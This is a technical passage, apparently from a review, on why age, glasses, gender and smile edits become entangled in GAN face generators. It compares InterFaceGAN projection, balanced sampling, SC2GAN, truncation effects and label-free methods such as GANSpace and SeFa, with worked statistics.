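To fix this, White replicated photographs until the data were balanced across both attributes, then computed the averages. For example, counting each smiling man 1.8 times and each unsmiling man 1.1 times makes both groups half male, so the M terms cancel. In White's example, the smile then disappeared without the face becoming more masculine, though the evidence for this is a picture rather than a measurement. He changed only the weights in an average, without retraining the model or altering any labels, so the mix of fitting samples must have caused the difference.

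White did the same for smiling and having an open mouth. In CelebA, 75% of smiling people have their mouths open, compared with 23% of the others, so the unbalanced smile vector contains about half of the open-mouth shift. After balancing, he could change the two separately. White considers the link with the mouth a fact about faces and the link with gender a result of sampling bias, though an average treats both in the same way. He doesn't show that sampling produced the gender gap, and women may smile more often for cameras.

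### Labels and the blur vector

White's vector for removing blur also brightened pictures, which he blamed on CelebA's labelling of dark photographs. He could not rebalance the data because CelebA has no label for brightness. Instead, he applied a blur filter to a large set of training photographs, encoded the original and blurred versions, and subtracted one average code from the other. Every photograph appeared in both groups, so the groups differed only in blur. The new vector reduced blur without brightening the picture.

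This experiment shows that the brightening came from the labelled examples, but not that the labellers were at fault. Dark photographs may really be blurrier, because cameras need longer exposures in dim light. Adding blur by computer removes the link between darkness and blur, whether it came from the labellers or from the photographs. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the blur directly and checking whether labellers called dark photographs blurry more often than equally blurred bright ones.

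A labelling habit of this kind would affect an InterFaceGAN direction only if the attribute classifier had learned it too.

### How closely the generator copies its data

In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) varied the racial makeup of the training data and measured the racial makeup of the generated faces. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a variant of StyleGAN2, on three sets of 12,000 photographs that were 80%, 50% and 20% Black faces, with the rest white. Paid annotators then judged the perceived race of 1,000 images from each generator. For all three generators, the share of Black faces in the training data fell within the 95% confidence interval for their share in the generated images.

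Since only the photographs differed, they must have caused the differences in output. The intervals extend about 3 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small distortion. It also varied only how common one attribute was, not how strongly two attributes were correlated.

The standard StyleGAN2 model of FFHQ also closely reproduces how often single attributes appear. Karakas and colleagues found glasses on 22% of the photographs and 20% of the generated faces. Young people made up 72% of the photographs and 70% of the generated faces, smiling people 57% and 56%, and men 42% of both. The model reproduces combinations of attributes less closely. Women with glasses fell from 8% of the photographs to 5% of the generated faces, while men with glasses rose from 14% to 15%. The correlation between being male and wearing glasses therefore rose from 0.23 to 0.33, although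 this comparison used only 1,000 generated faces.

*Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (Tan, Shen and Zhou, 2020) concluded that StyleGAN2 amplifies the imbalance in FFHQ. The paper measured imbalance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, which is 0 when every combination of attributes is equally common and grows as their shares become more unequal. For age and eyeglasses together, the divergence rose from 0.2994 in the photographs to 0.4079 in the generated faces.

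That rise does not all reflect a stronger link between age and glasses, because the joint figure also goes up if glasses or old people become rarer on their own. Mathematically, it is the sum of three parts:

joint imbalance = imbalance of age + imbalance of glasses + mutual information

Mutual information measures the association between the two attributes and is 0 when they are independent. Karakas and colleagues used the same measure on 10,000 generated faces, so the same subtraction works for both studies:

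| Study | Images | Glasses alone | Age alone | Both together | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | FFHQ | 0.191 | 0.034 | 0.299 | 0.074 |
| Tan and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | 0.246 | 0.059 | 0.408 | 0.103 |
| Karakas and colleagues | FFHQ | 0.186 | 0.091 | 0.355 | 0.078 |
| Karakas and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | 0.180 | 0.109 | 0.384 | 0.095 |

Both studies show a somewhat stronger link in the generated faces than in the training photographs. Converted to a correlation between yes/no labels, the mutual information rises from about 0.39 to 0.46 in Tan and colleagues' figures and from 0.41 to 0.46 in Karakas and colleagues'. The stronger link accounts for only about a quarter of the increase in Tan and colleagues' joint figure.

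For gender and glasses, mutual information barely changed in Tan and colleagues' figures (0.032 to 0.033) and rose a little in the other study (0.041 to 0.052), so the sample of 1,000 faces probably overstated the change. StyleGAN2 seems to reproduce the correlations in its training data and slightly strengthen the one between age and glasses. These results all rely on classifiers, which may miss faint or malformed frames in generated images.

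Older GANs distorted their data much more. In *Imagining an Engineer* (2018), human judges saw mostly feminine features in 16.67% of the training images and 5.08% of the generated ones. Those percentages match 10 faces out of 60 and 3 out of 59, so the evidence is weak. *Imperfect ImaGANation* (2020) reports that the share of feminine faces fell from 20% to 6.67% with DCGAN. The share of non-white faces fell from 24% to 1.33% with DCGAN and to 11.33% with ProGAN.

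Similarly, *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) reports that the most common biases in the real images became stronger in the generated ones, while the least common artefacts became rarer. The datasets differ too much for a strict comparison, but amplification looks like a failure to learn the rarer parts of the data, and it is weaker in StyleGAN2 than it was in DCGAN.

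### Truncation

Even a faithful generator can produce unrepresentative faces if its users avoid some of its codes. Karras and colleagues note that a generator is likely to have difficulty learning the sparse regions of its training data. Their remedy is truncation, which pulls every code in W towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Truncation leaves the code unchanged at ψ = 1 and turns every face into the average face at ψ = 0. Values in between improve average image quality but reduce variety. Truncation also favours whichever group is in the majority. For the FFHQ generator, Maluleke and colleagues found that Black people made up 4% of the generated faces without truncation and 0% at ψ = 0.5. In the generator trained on mostly Black faces, truncation produced predominantly Black faces.

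To estimate the size of the effect, suppose an attribute appears when a code lies more than t standard deviations from the average along some direction, and that positions along this direction are normally distributed. Shrinking the codes by ψ then has the same effect as raising the threshold to t/ψ. An attribute found on 4% of faces would drop to about 0.02% at ψ = 0.5. One found on 20% would drop to about 11% at ψ = 0.7, the value Shen and colleagues used for StyleGAN's first eight layers.

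In this model, truncation shrinks all the codes by the same factor, so it doesn't change the fitted directions or the angles between them. It affects how often glasses appear much more than it affects the glasses direction.

### CelebA-HQ and FFHQ

If attribute directions reflect correlations in the training data, they should differ between generators trained on different datasets. Shen and colleagues report that smile and gender are uncorrelated in CelebA-HQ but entangled in FFHQ. Making faces more masculine lowered the smile score by 0.07 in PGGAN, which was trained on CelebA-HQ, and by 0.24 in the Z space of StyleGAN, which was trained on FFHQ.

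However, PGGAN and StyleGAN also have different architectures, so the dataset may not be responsible. In StyleGAN's W space, the same kind of edit lowered the smile score by only 0.07. This edit used the same generator and training photographs as the one in Z, so the choice of latent space made as much difference as the change of dataset and architecture.

The measured correlations vary by source. For gender and smiling, White's table gives −0.13 in the full CelebA dataset, from which CelebA-HQ comes. In FFHQ, 62% of the women and 50% of the men smile according to Karakas and colleagues' figures, which gives −0.12, so by these numbers the two datasets hardly differ. Selecting CelebA-HQ's photographs for quality may have removed most of the correlation, or Shen and colleagues' classifier scores may reflect something that yes/no labels do not.

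Fard and colleagues ran another classifier on 10,000 StyleGAN faces, and it labelled 98% of the women and 76% of the men as happy. The correlation between being male and being labelled happy is about −0.33. They attribute entanglement to imbalanced training sets, but they did not test this by training a generator on a more balanced set.

### Independent codes and correlated attributes

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give a theoretical reason why correlated data should lead to entangled codes. They consider a generative model whose latent variables are independent, and data whose underlying factors are correlated, such as body height and foot length.

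If one latent number controlled only height and another only foot length, the model would choose the two independently and generate far too many tall people with tiny feet. A model that mixes the two factors in its latent numbers can match the data better. Their Proposition 1 assumes that a smooth, reversible mapping turns the distribution of the factors into that of the latent numbers. Under that assumption, a model can fit the data perfectly only if its latent numbers do not correspond one-to-one to the factors.

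A small example shows what this does and doesn't rule out. Treat age and glasses as two standard normal quantities with a correlation of 0.6. A model with two independent latent numbers can produce them as

age = z₁

glasses = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

The glasses score has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and covariance 0.6 with age, as required, but changing z₁ changes both attributes, so the model is entangled in Träuble and colleagues' sense. Age can still be edited alone, because moving the code by (1, −0.75) adds 1 to age and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 to glasses. Projecting the glasses direction out of the age direction gives the same direction. Correlated data can therefore prevent a model from having separate coordinates for age and glasses while still allowing separate edits.

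Träuble and colleagues then trained VAEs on simple images in which they controlled the correlations. They drew the values c₁ and c₂ of two factors with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α puts the factors on the same scale and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. All other factors varied independently. They trained 2,880 models this way, using six types of VAE. (Further experiments with extra supervision brought the total to 4,260.) Their entanglement score measures how hard it is to separate two factors using the latent codes:

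| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The score for the correlated pair rises with the strength of the correlation in all three datasets, while the scores for the other pairs do not change. The researchers set the correlations themselves, so this is evidence that the correlation causes the rise, but the effect is large only in Shapes3D.

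A Shapes3D model that had mixed up size and viewing angle could still reconstruct combinations that never occurred in training. Linear regression on just 100 labelled examples undid much of the mixing, reducing the score at the strongest correlation from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 examples reduced it only slightly further, to 0.15.

The theoretical argument should apply approximately to a GAN's Z space, because it depends on independent inputs and an output that matches the data, not on how the model learns. It also assumes a smooth mapping, which is not strictly true here because a face either has glasses or doesn't. W is different because the mapping network can build correlations into the distribution of the codes.

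The experiments are harder to apply to face GANs. Träuble and colleagues used small synthetic images and left high-resolution ones as an open question. Their VAEs were also trained with the aim of giving each factor its own coordinate, whereas InterFaceGAN looks for directions that combine all 512 latent coordinates. A score for how well a model separates factors also doesn't measure the side effects of an edit.

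### Which codes the researcher fits

Because InterFaceGAN fits its directions to random codes, any link between age and glasses must come from the generator or the classifier. Keeping only the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scores might seem to make things worse, because it makes the two groups differ more in age as well as in glasses. Take the linear model with a cosine of 0.38 between the age and glasses normals, and suppose that half of all faces count as old and 5% wear glasses:

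| How the groups are formed | Old faces in the "glasses" group | Old faces in the "no glasses" group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with glasses, everyone without | 80% | 48% |
| Top 2% and bottom 2% by glasses score | 84% | 16% |

In the linear model this does no harm, because the class-mean direction still points along the glasses normal. It could do harm if the classifier gives its highest glasses scores to old men in glasses, because the most extreme examples would then be unusually old and male for reasons unrelated to the glasses. Changing the mix of fitting samples can change a direction in a GAN, as Chen and colleagues found when they added rare combinations of attributes.

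### The missing experiment

Each intervention study tested only part of the path from training photographs to directions. Maluleke and colleagues changed a GAN's training photographs but did not vary a correlation between attributes or fit any directions. Träuble and colleagues varied correlations, but in VAEs. White changed the samples used to fit directions but did not change the generator, and neither did Chen and colleagues, who also changed those samples. None of these studies trained GANs on faces with different correlations between age and glasses and then compared the edits.

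Such an experiment looks feasible. Tan and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 3,600 of FFHQ's 70,000 photographs, about 5%, show young people in glasses. A training set with equal numbers of all four combinations of age and glasses could therefore contain about 14,000 photographs, more than Maluleke and colleagues used for each of their generators. A second set of the same size could have the same shares of old people and of people in glasses but keep the original correlation between age and glasses.

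If the linear model is right, the normals to the age and glasses boundaries in Z should be nearly perpendicular in the generator trained on the balanced set, but not in the other one. If ageing a face in that generator still added glasses, the correlation in the photographs could not be the only cause of the entanglement.

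## Balancing the samples before fitting a direction

Training several GANs on different sets of photographs takes a lot of computation, but changing the codes used to fit a direction takes little. Doubinsky and colleagues fit their directions to equal numbers of codes for every combination of attributes, so that young women in glasses count as much as old men in glasses. White had similarly balanced his averages by replicating photographs. Doubinsky and colleagues argue that correlations in the training photographs carry over to the generated faces and then bias the directions. If they are right, balancing the codes should reduce that bias, so their experiments test this explanation as well as the balancing method.

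### Equal draws from every combination

For PGGAN, balanced sampling works like this:

1. Generate a million faces and classify each by glasses, gender, smile and age. Discard any face that the classifier labels with less than 90% confidence.
2. Sort the codes into a table with one cell for each combination of the four labels, which makes 2⁴ = 16 cells.
3. Pick a cell at random, with every cell equally likely, and take a random code from it without putting it back. Repeat until there are 1,000 codes, or about 62 per cell.
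4. For each attribute, compute the class-mean direction from the roughly 500 codes with it and the roughly 500 without it.

In a random PGGAN sample, most people in glasses are old men and most people without glasses are young women. In the balanced sample, half of the people in glasses are male and half are old, and the same is true of the people without glasses.

Doubinsky and colleagues based the sample size on the cell with the fewest codes. If that cell held only about 62 codes, PGGAN produced one usable face of that kind in every 16,000, and doubling the balanced sample would require generating another million faces. Each extra attribute also doubles the number of cells, so balancing all 40 of CelebA's attributes would require more than a trillion cells.

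### Results in Z

The balanced directions had these effects on PGGAN's faces:

| Edit | Change in glasses score | Change in male score | Change in smile score | Change in young score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add glasses | 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Make more masculine | 0.01 | 0.42 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Add a smile | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Make younger | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.14 |

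Balancing improved the glasses edit most. For each point of glasses score gained, the gender score changes by 0.22, compared with 0.37 with projection and 0.87 with neither method. Projection did slightly better than balancing on the gender edit, though, and the youth edit still changes the gender score almost as much as the age score.

In the journal version of the paper, Doubinsky and colleagues repeated the comparison and concluded that balancing and projection are about equally good in PGGAN. They measured each edit's side effects as the mean size of the changes in the non-target scores. Balancing had smaller side effects for glasses (0.038 against 0.055), while projection had smaller ones for gender (0.018 against 0.041) and age (0.055 against 0.072).

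The journal version also gives the edit size as 2.0 instead of the preprint's 0.2. The measured effects are nearly the same in both, so 0.2 was probably a misprint. A 2-unit edit also fits the earlier results. If a direction from 1,000 codes has a cosine of about 0.75 with the true normal, the edit moves a face 1.5 units along that normal, which is about the distance needed to produce the change in the glasses score.

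### Why balancing resembles projection

Suppose age is the attribute to edit and glasses the one to protect. In the linear model, a face's glasses score is λn·z, where n is the glasses normal. The average score of a group is then λn times the group's average code. Subtracting the young group's average from the old group's gives

difference in average glasses score = λ n·(z̄_old − z̄_young) = λ n·d

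where d is the class-mean age direction. If the two groups have the same average glasses score, n·d must be zero. The age direction is then at right angles to the glasses normal, and moving along it leaves the glasses score alone.

With Gaussian codes, balancing and projection would give the same age direction if balancing made the average glasses scores exactly equal. Balancing selects codes only by their age and glasses labels, and the codes are symmetric in every direction perpendicular to the age and glasses normals. The age direction d therefore lies in the plane of those two normals. Equal average glasses scores would also make d perpendicular to the glasses normal, and the only line in the plane that meets this condition is the one projection finds.

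In practice balancing makes the label counts equal, not the average scores. Suppose old people are more often men. Among people labelled "male", the old ones will then tend to have somewhat higher male scores than the young ones, and the same goes for people labelled "female". Some of the side effect survives. Here is the result for two attributes that each occur in half of all faces and whose normals have a cosine of 0.5, close to the 0.49 for age and gender in PGGAN:

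| Method | Side effect per unit of intended change | Cosine between the two edit directions |
|---|---|---|
| Class means of random codes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Class means of balanced codes | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Projection | 0 | −0.50 |

Balancing removes about 60% of the side effect in this example. In measurements on PGGAN, it reduced the gender edit's effect on age by 77% and the youth edit's effect on gender by 58%.

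The last column probably explains why Doubinsky and colleagues found, to their surprise, that their balanced directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. Balancing by label moves the cosine part of the way from 0.5 to −0.5, and it happens to stop near zero. Sampling noise from using only 1,000 codes brings the −0.14 even closer to zero, to about −0.08.

Whether two edits are independent depends on the angle between each edit and the other attribute's normal, not on the angle between the two edits. In the example, the two cleanest edits have a cosine of −0.5, which contradicts Doubinsky and colleagues' suggestion that orthogonality could be a necessary condition for independent controls.

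This also explains why projecting the balanced directions off one another slightly increased entanglement in their tests. Projection removes the cosine of −0.08 by adding a little of the second direction to the first, which raises the side effect in the example from 0.20 to about 0.27.

### An SVM partly undoes the balancing

The choice of fitting method turned out to matter as much as the choice of codes. These are the journal version's results for PGGAN's glasses edit:

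| Codes | Fitting method | Effect on glasses | Average side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | SVM, C = 1 | 0.386 | 0.205 |
| Balanced | SVM, C = 1 | 0.326 | 0.118 |
| Balanced | SVM, C = 0.001 | 0.323 | 0.069 |
| Balanced | Class means | 0.286 | 0.038 |

With the same balanced codes, an SVM at the usual setting leaves three times as much side effect as the class-mean direction. The linear model explains this difference. If a flat boundary separates faces with glasses from faces without, changing how many codes come from each region does not move it. Given enough codes, an SVM with a heavy penalty for errors (a high C) would therefore return the original, entangled normal even if the sample was well balanced. Balancing does change the class-mean direction, because that direction depends on where the codes lie. Lowering C brings the SVM's direction closer to the class-mean direction.

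Balancing the sample reduces side effects in Z, which is useful for editing, but this is only weak evidence for Doubinsky and colleagues' view that an unbalanced fitting sample causes them. In Z, random codes already give the correct average gradient for glasses. The side effects arise because that gradient overlaps with those for age and gender, and the overlap comes from the generator or the classifier. Balancing finds a different direction that mostly avoids the overlap, and it would do so whether the overlap came from correlations in the photographs, the generator's architecture or classifier error.

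### Mixed results in W

Balancing is more interesting to test in W, where projection has almost nothing to subtract. In the preprint, it barely helped StyleGAN's youth edit. The side effect on glasses shrank from −0.11 to −0.09, but the side effect on gender grew from −0.11 to −0.15, and the intended effect stayed at 0.20. Results for the other edits were mixed. Adding glasses affected age less (−0.04 instead of −0.09) but smiling more (−0.07 instead of 0.02), and the masculine edit's effect on smiling shrank from −0.22 to −0.10.

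The journal version adds two later generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. The average side effects of the youth edit in W were:

| Generator | InterFaceGAN | Balanced class means |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 0.076 | 0.046 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.021 | 0.055 |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.077 | 0.051 |

Balancing more than doubled the side effect in StyleGAN2. Even for StyleGAN, the two versions of the paper give different results. The preprint's figures average 0.087 before balancing and 0.083 after. Differences of this size between runs make it hard to say how much balancing helps the age direction in W.

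Some individual attributes improved clearly. In StyleGAN3's W space, an edit that narrowed the eyes was entangled with smiling. When Doubinsky and colleagues balanced the sample for smiling alone, which needs only four cells, the average side effect fell from 0.120 to 0.055 and the intended effect grew.

Balancing reduced the side effect on glasses by only 0.02, which is some evidence about why age and glasses stay linked. Equal average glasses scores put d at right angles to n if the score is linear, even if the codes aren't Gaussian. Balancing should therefore also help when codes vary more along some axes than others. In the earlier two-coordinate example, it gives the clean direction (4, 1), which projection between class means missed. If uneven variances were the main problem in W, the side effect should have fallen by much more. The small drop favours a nonlinear relationship as the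 explanation, although noise from the small sample and imperfect balancing may account for part of the result.

### When the rare cells run out

A larger sample reduces noise, but the rare cells cannot supply it. Balancing 10,000 codes over 16 cells takes 625 from each. When a cell is empty, the procedure skips it and draws from the others, so the old correlations creep back in. The average side effects for PGGAN show this:

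| Fitting sample | Glasses edit | Gender edit | Youth edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 codes, balanced | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 codes, rare cells run out | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.108 |
| 10,000 codes, rare codes repeated | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 random codes, InterFaceGAN | 0.238 | 0.141 | 0.137 |

Repeating the rare codes restores most of the benefit and strengthens the edits. The effect on glasses rises from 0.286 to 0.367, presumably because the common cells now contribute many more distinct codes, which reduces noise. The rare cells contribute no new codes, so if most of the 60 or so faces in one of them also wore hats, repeating them would make the direction add hats too. Doubinsky and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled attributes can stay entangled and that oversampling occasionally makes this worse.

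Another option is to keep all the codes and weight each one according to how common its combination of attributes is. Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2023) did this in a later method, described in *Wasserstein Loss for Semantic Editing in the Latent Space of GANs*. However, a rare code with a large weight has the same drawback as a rare code repeated many times.

### SC2GAN makes its own rare examples

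Chen and colleagues object to plain balancing for three reasons. Few codes with rare combinations are available. These may lie close to the boundary, where they do little to shift it. The generator was also trained little in those regions, so the new direction can produce poor images. In their StyleGAN2 example, a direction fitted to balanced codes reduced the entanglement but made the image unnaturally dark.

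Their alternative, SC2GAN, manufactures the missing examples. For age and glasses, it goes as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 faces, label them with classifiers and fit an ordinary age direction in W to the most confident examples. This direction adds glasses.
2. Move codes along the ordinary directions, but only at some of StyleGAN2's 18 layers, which turns them into W+ codes. With the right layers, this produces old people without glasses and young people with them.
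3. For each edited image, search for a single W code that reproduces it when all the layers receive that code. The search minimises the difference between the two images.
4. Add these codes to the original ones, so that glasses are about equally common among the old and the young, and fit the age direction again from scratch.
5. Edit new faces by moving along the corrected direction at all layers.

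Stopping after step 2 and relying on edits to selected layers is not enough. When Chen and colleagues aged a child this way, the edit avoided glasses but failed to produce sagging cheeks and drooping eyelids. The corrected W direction produced these signs of age without adding glasses. The layer edits only have to supply examples of the missing combinations, and the original old faces can still supply the full signs of age.

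The corrected codes come from an optimisation, so they may differ systematically from natural ones. If the old and young groups contain the same share of corrected codes, any such difference should largely cancel out.

Chen and colleagues tested SC2GAN with InterFaceGAN's SVM directions and with directions based on a classifier's gradients. Attribute Dependency fell for both methods and for every attribute they plotted. In a further comparison, adding more corrected codes made glasses less noticeable during ageing, a useful check because it ties the improvement to the added codes. But the evidence consists of curves and example images, and the curves average over several side effects, so we can't tell from them how much of the glasses problem remains.

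### Weighing the two methods

Doubinsky and colleagues provide the better measurements, having tested four generators and scored thousands of edited faces. Their case for balancing in Z is strong. SC2GAN addresses the harder problem of ageing a face in W without adding glasses. Its example images look convincing, but Chen and colleagues tested it on only one generator.

The two studies' results for StyleGAN2 are hard to compare. In Doubinsky and colleagues' test, the InterFaceGAN youth direction had an average side effect of only 0.021, which left little to fix, while Chen and colleagues show glasses clearly appearing with age. The direction and length of the edits may explain the difference. Few faces start with glasses that a fixed step towards youth could remove, and a nonlinear link between age and glasses may show up only in long moves towards old age.

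Chen and colleagues' evidence against plain balancing is also limited. It rests on example images, and they refitted an SVM and a gradient-based classifier, not class means. Since an SVM partly undoes the balancing, class means might have done better with the same codes. They would not fix the darkening, though, if the rare codes themselves produce dark images. A fair comparison would fit class means to both the plain balanced codes and SC2GAN's merged set, then measure the glasses score as faces age by increasing amounts.

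Both methods also depend on the labels that sort faces into combinations. If glasses make the classifier more likely to label a face old, the faces with glasses that it confidently labels young will look unusually young. Balancing then distorts the directions the same way projection does. A classifier trained on balanced images might be less prone to this error. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) generates such training images by moving codes in a GAN's latent space, much as SC2GAN does in its second step.

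### Combinations the generator barely learned

Rebalancing the samples changes the fitted direction but not the generator. If the generator renders a combination of attributes badly, even a perfectly fitted direction will lead to bad images of it. If no latent code produces the combination, there are no samples to fill its cell.

A generator can sometimes still produce combinations of attributes that are rare in its samples, and there is fairly good evidence of this for age and glasses in StyleGAN2. The evidence includes the W codes that Chen and colleagues found. Karakas and colleagues also made all four combinations almost equally common without retraining the network. They found one style channel that controls glasses and another that controls age, then shifted each by an amount that depends on the value of the other. This reduced the joint imbalance, measured as before by the divergence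 from equal shares, from 0.384 to 0.016. Because a classifier judged the results, these figures show that the network can produce recognisable faces of each kind, but they don't show whether all of them look equally good.

GANs also seem able to produce combinations of attributes that were absent from their training data. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained GANs and variational autoencoders on pictures of simple objects in which one shape appeared in only a quarter of the possible colours. The models almost never produced that shape in a new colour when there were 16 possible combinations of shape and colour, but produced it in all the colours about equally often when there were 81. Faces vary in far more ways, which might help a generator combine attributes, but the experiment used artificial scenes.

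Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Inclusive GAN* that the generator covers minority groups with varied appearances less well. They attribute this to GAN training, which rewards each generated image for resembling some real photograph but does not require every real photograph to have a generated counterpart. *Sampling Strategies for Mitigating Bias in Face Synthesis Methods* (2024) similarly reports that StyleGAN2's age and gender biases seem stronger among its high-quality images.

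Yu and colleagues address this by retraining the generator with an additional loss term. For each training photograph, the method finds the closest of many generated images and adjusts the generator to bring that image closer to the photograph. A variant applies this term only to a chosen minority, such as young people in glasses. That could fill a cell that sampling leaves empty, but it would require training a new generator and fitting every direction again.

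## Alternatives to a single labelled direction

Projection, balancing and SC2GAN all need attribute labels to find one fixed vector per attribute. GANSpace and SeFa find directions without labels. Other methods use labels but apply the edit to only part of the generator, or compute a different direction for each face.

### Directions without labels

*GANSpace* (2020), by Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, finds directions by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of identifying the directions in which data vary most. For StyleGAN, it draws many random codes, maps them to W and computes their covariance matrix Σ. The editing directions are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the vectors vₖ that Σ stretches without turning:

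Σvₖ = σₖ²vₖ

Here σₖ² is the variance of the codes along vₖ, and the directions with the largest variance come first. An edit adds αvₖ to a code, as before.

PCA on Z would be pointless, because Gaussian codes vary equally in every direction. For generators without a W space, GANSpace therefore runs PCA on the numbers in an early layer. If xⱼ holds sample j's coordinates along the resulting components, linear regression finds the matrix U that minimises

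sum over j of |zⱼ − Uxⱼ|²

and the columns of U serve as directions in Z. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes this version for BigGAN, which generates many kinds of image.

SeFa needs no samples at all, only the generator's weights. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) starts from the first transformation that the generator applies to a code, y = Az + b. In PGGAN, A turns the code into the first block of image features. In StyleGAN, A stacks the matrices that turn w into the styles of the chosen layers. After an edit the output is

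A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

so the change, αAn, is the same for every face. SeFa picks the unit vectors n that make |An|² largest, which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues.

*OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace performs PCA on the codes. With Gaussian codes, the two can coincide. If GANSpace ran PCA on the output of that first transformation, the regression would recover the eigenvectors of AᵀA. In StyleGAN they differ, because GANSpace selects directions along which the codes vary widely, while SeFa selects those that strongly change the styles.

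Neither calculation involves age or glasses, so a person has to look at the edits and name them. The eigenvectors are perpendicular by construction, so they cannot include both the projected age edit and the projected glasses edit for PGGAN, which have a cosine of −0.38 in the linear model.

PCA can also mix attributes that are not correlated at all. Take two independent coordinates with variances of 4 and 1, as in the earlier examples, and let

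age = w₁ + 2w₂

glasses = −w₁ + 2w₂

The covariance of the two scores is −4 + 4 = 0. The principal components are the two coordinates, and moving along either one changes both scores. One unit along w₁ adds 1 to age and subtracts 1 from glasses, while one unit along w₂ adds 2 to both.

Naveh and Hel-Or (2022), in *Multi-Directional Subspace Editing in Style-Space*, blame biases in the training data for SeFa's tendency to mix age with glasses. Biased data may well contribute, but the example shows that a method based only on large variation can mix attributes even when the training data is unbiased.

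Yao, Newson and colleagues compared several methods on real photographs in *A Latent Transformer for Disentangled Face Editing in Images and Videos* (2021) and found that GANSpace added eyeglasses when it changed age. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (2023), Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan also found that GANSpace's edits were high quality but could be highly entangled. They improved both quality and disentanglement by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for components that are statistically independent rather than just uncorrelated.

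### Editing at selected layers

GANSpace reduces the mixing by applying each component at only a hand-picked set of StyleGAN's layers. An editor can do the same with a labelled direction, and InterFaceGAN's layer-by-layer results suggest which layers to choose. Since glasses depend almost entirely on layers 0 to 3, applying the age direction only at layers 4 to 7 should leave them unchanged.

Limiting the edit to layers 4 to 7 makes it weaker. Applied at all layers, the age direction raised the age score by 0.54. The separate effects of layers 4 to 7 add up to 0.42, but their combined effect is probably smaller, because the separate effects of all the layer groups add up to 0.75, more than the measured 0.54. The limited edit also leaves out some signs of age, as happened when Chen and colleagues aged an image of a child this way.

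Adding glasses without side effects is harder, because the gender direction has its largest effect (0.44) at layers 2–3. Editing only layers 0–1 would keep over half of the glasses effect (0.23 out of 0.41), and the age and gender directions have little effect there (0.09 and 0.05). But those layers also control pose. All of these figures measure a direction's effect on its own attribute, so finding side effects would still require re-scoring.

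In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints*, Shabrina, Putri and colleagues (2025) added bangs to men's faces, which is difficult because most people with bangs in the training photographs are women. They began with Predict, Prevent, and Evaluate (PPE), a method in which a trained network computes an edit for all 18 layers of a W+ code to match a text prompt. The edit changed the hair layers as intended, but also the layers that Shabrina and colleagues associate with gender and makeup. In their example, the man gained visible makeup and no longer looked like the same person.

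The remedy sets the "bangs" edit to zero outside the four hair layers, 4 to 7, which reduced its total length from 23.1 to 13.2. Squared lengths add up across layers, so if both figures come from the same edits, the hair layers held only about a third of the original edit's squared length. An edit spread evenly over all 18 layers would have had 22% there, so the original edit was barely concentrated on hair.

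Shabrina and colleagues report that the change in non-target attributes fell to nearly zero, but they measured it as movement of the latent code in the layers they had locked, where it had to be zero. They did not re-score the images for gender or makeup. InterFaceGAN's gender direction still raised the gender score by 0.10 at layers 4–5, so the hair layers also affect gender. The example images do look better, with bangs and without the makeup.

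### Editing single channels

StyleSpace editing is more selective still, because it changes the style value of just one channel. To find a channel for an attribute, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman take a small set of example faces that have it and measure how many standard deviations each channel's value lies from the population average. They then choose channels whose values differ strongly and consistently from that average across the examples. Yao and colleagues describe the resulting control as highly localised and disentangled.

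Editing a single channel suits attributes that occupy one part of the face. A channel that controls eyeglass frames can add glasses without changing the hair or skin. Age affects skin texture, hair and face shape, and InterFaceGAN's results show that it acts through many layers, so one channel is unlikely to produce the whole change. Combining channels brings back entanglement because, as Chen and colleagues point out, strongly correlated attributes largely share their most important channels.

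Karakas and colleagues shifted a single channel and changed how many faces a classifier labelled as young. One convincing sign of age may be enough to change the label, so this result doesn't show that the channel aged the whole face.

### Paths that depend on the face

If the link between age and glasses is nonlinear, a fixed direction will correct some faces too much and others too little. StyleFlow, which Abdal, Zhu and colleagues published in 2021, replaces the direction with a normalising flow, a reversible network that converts one probability distribution into another. The flow φ turns Gaussian noise u into a latent code, given a list of attributes. To edit a face with attributes a, StyleFlow runs the flow backwards, changes the list to a′ and runs it forwards again:

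u = φ⁻¹(w; a)

w′ = φ(u; a′)

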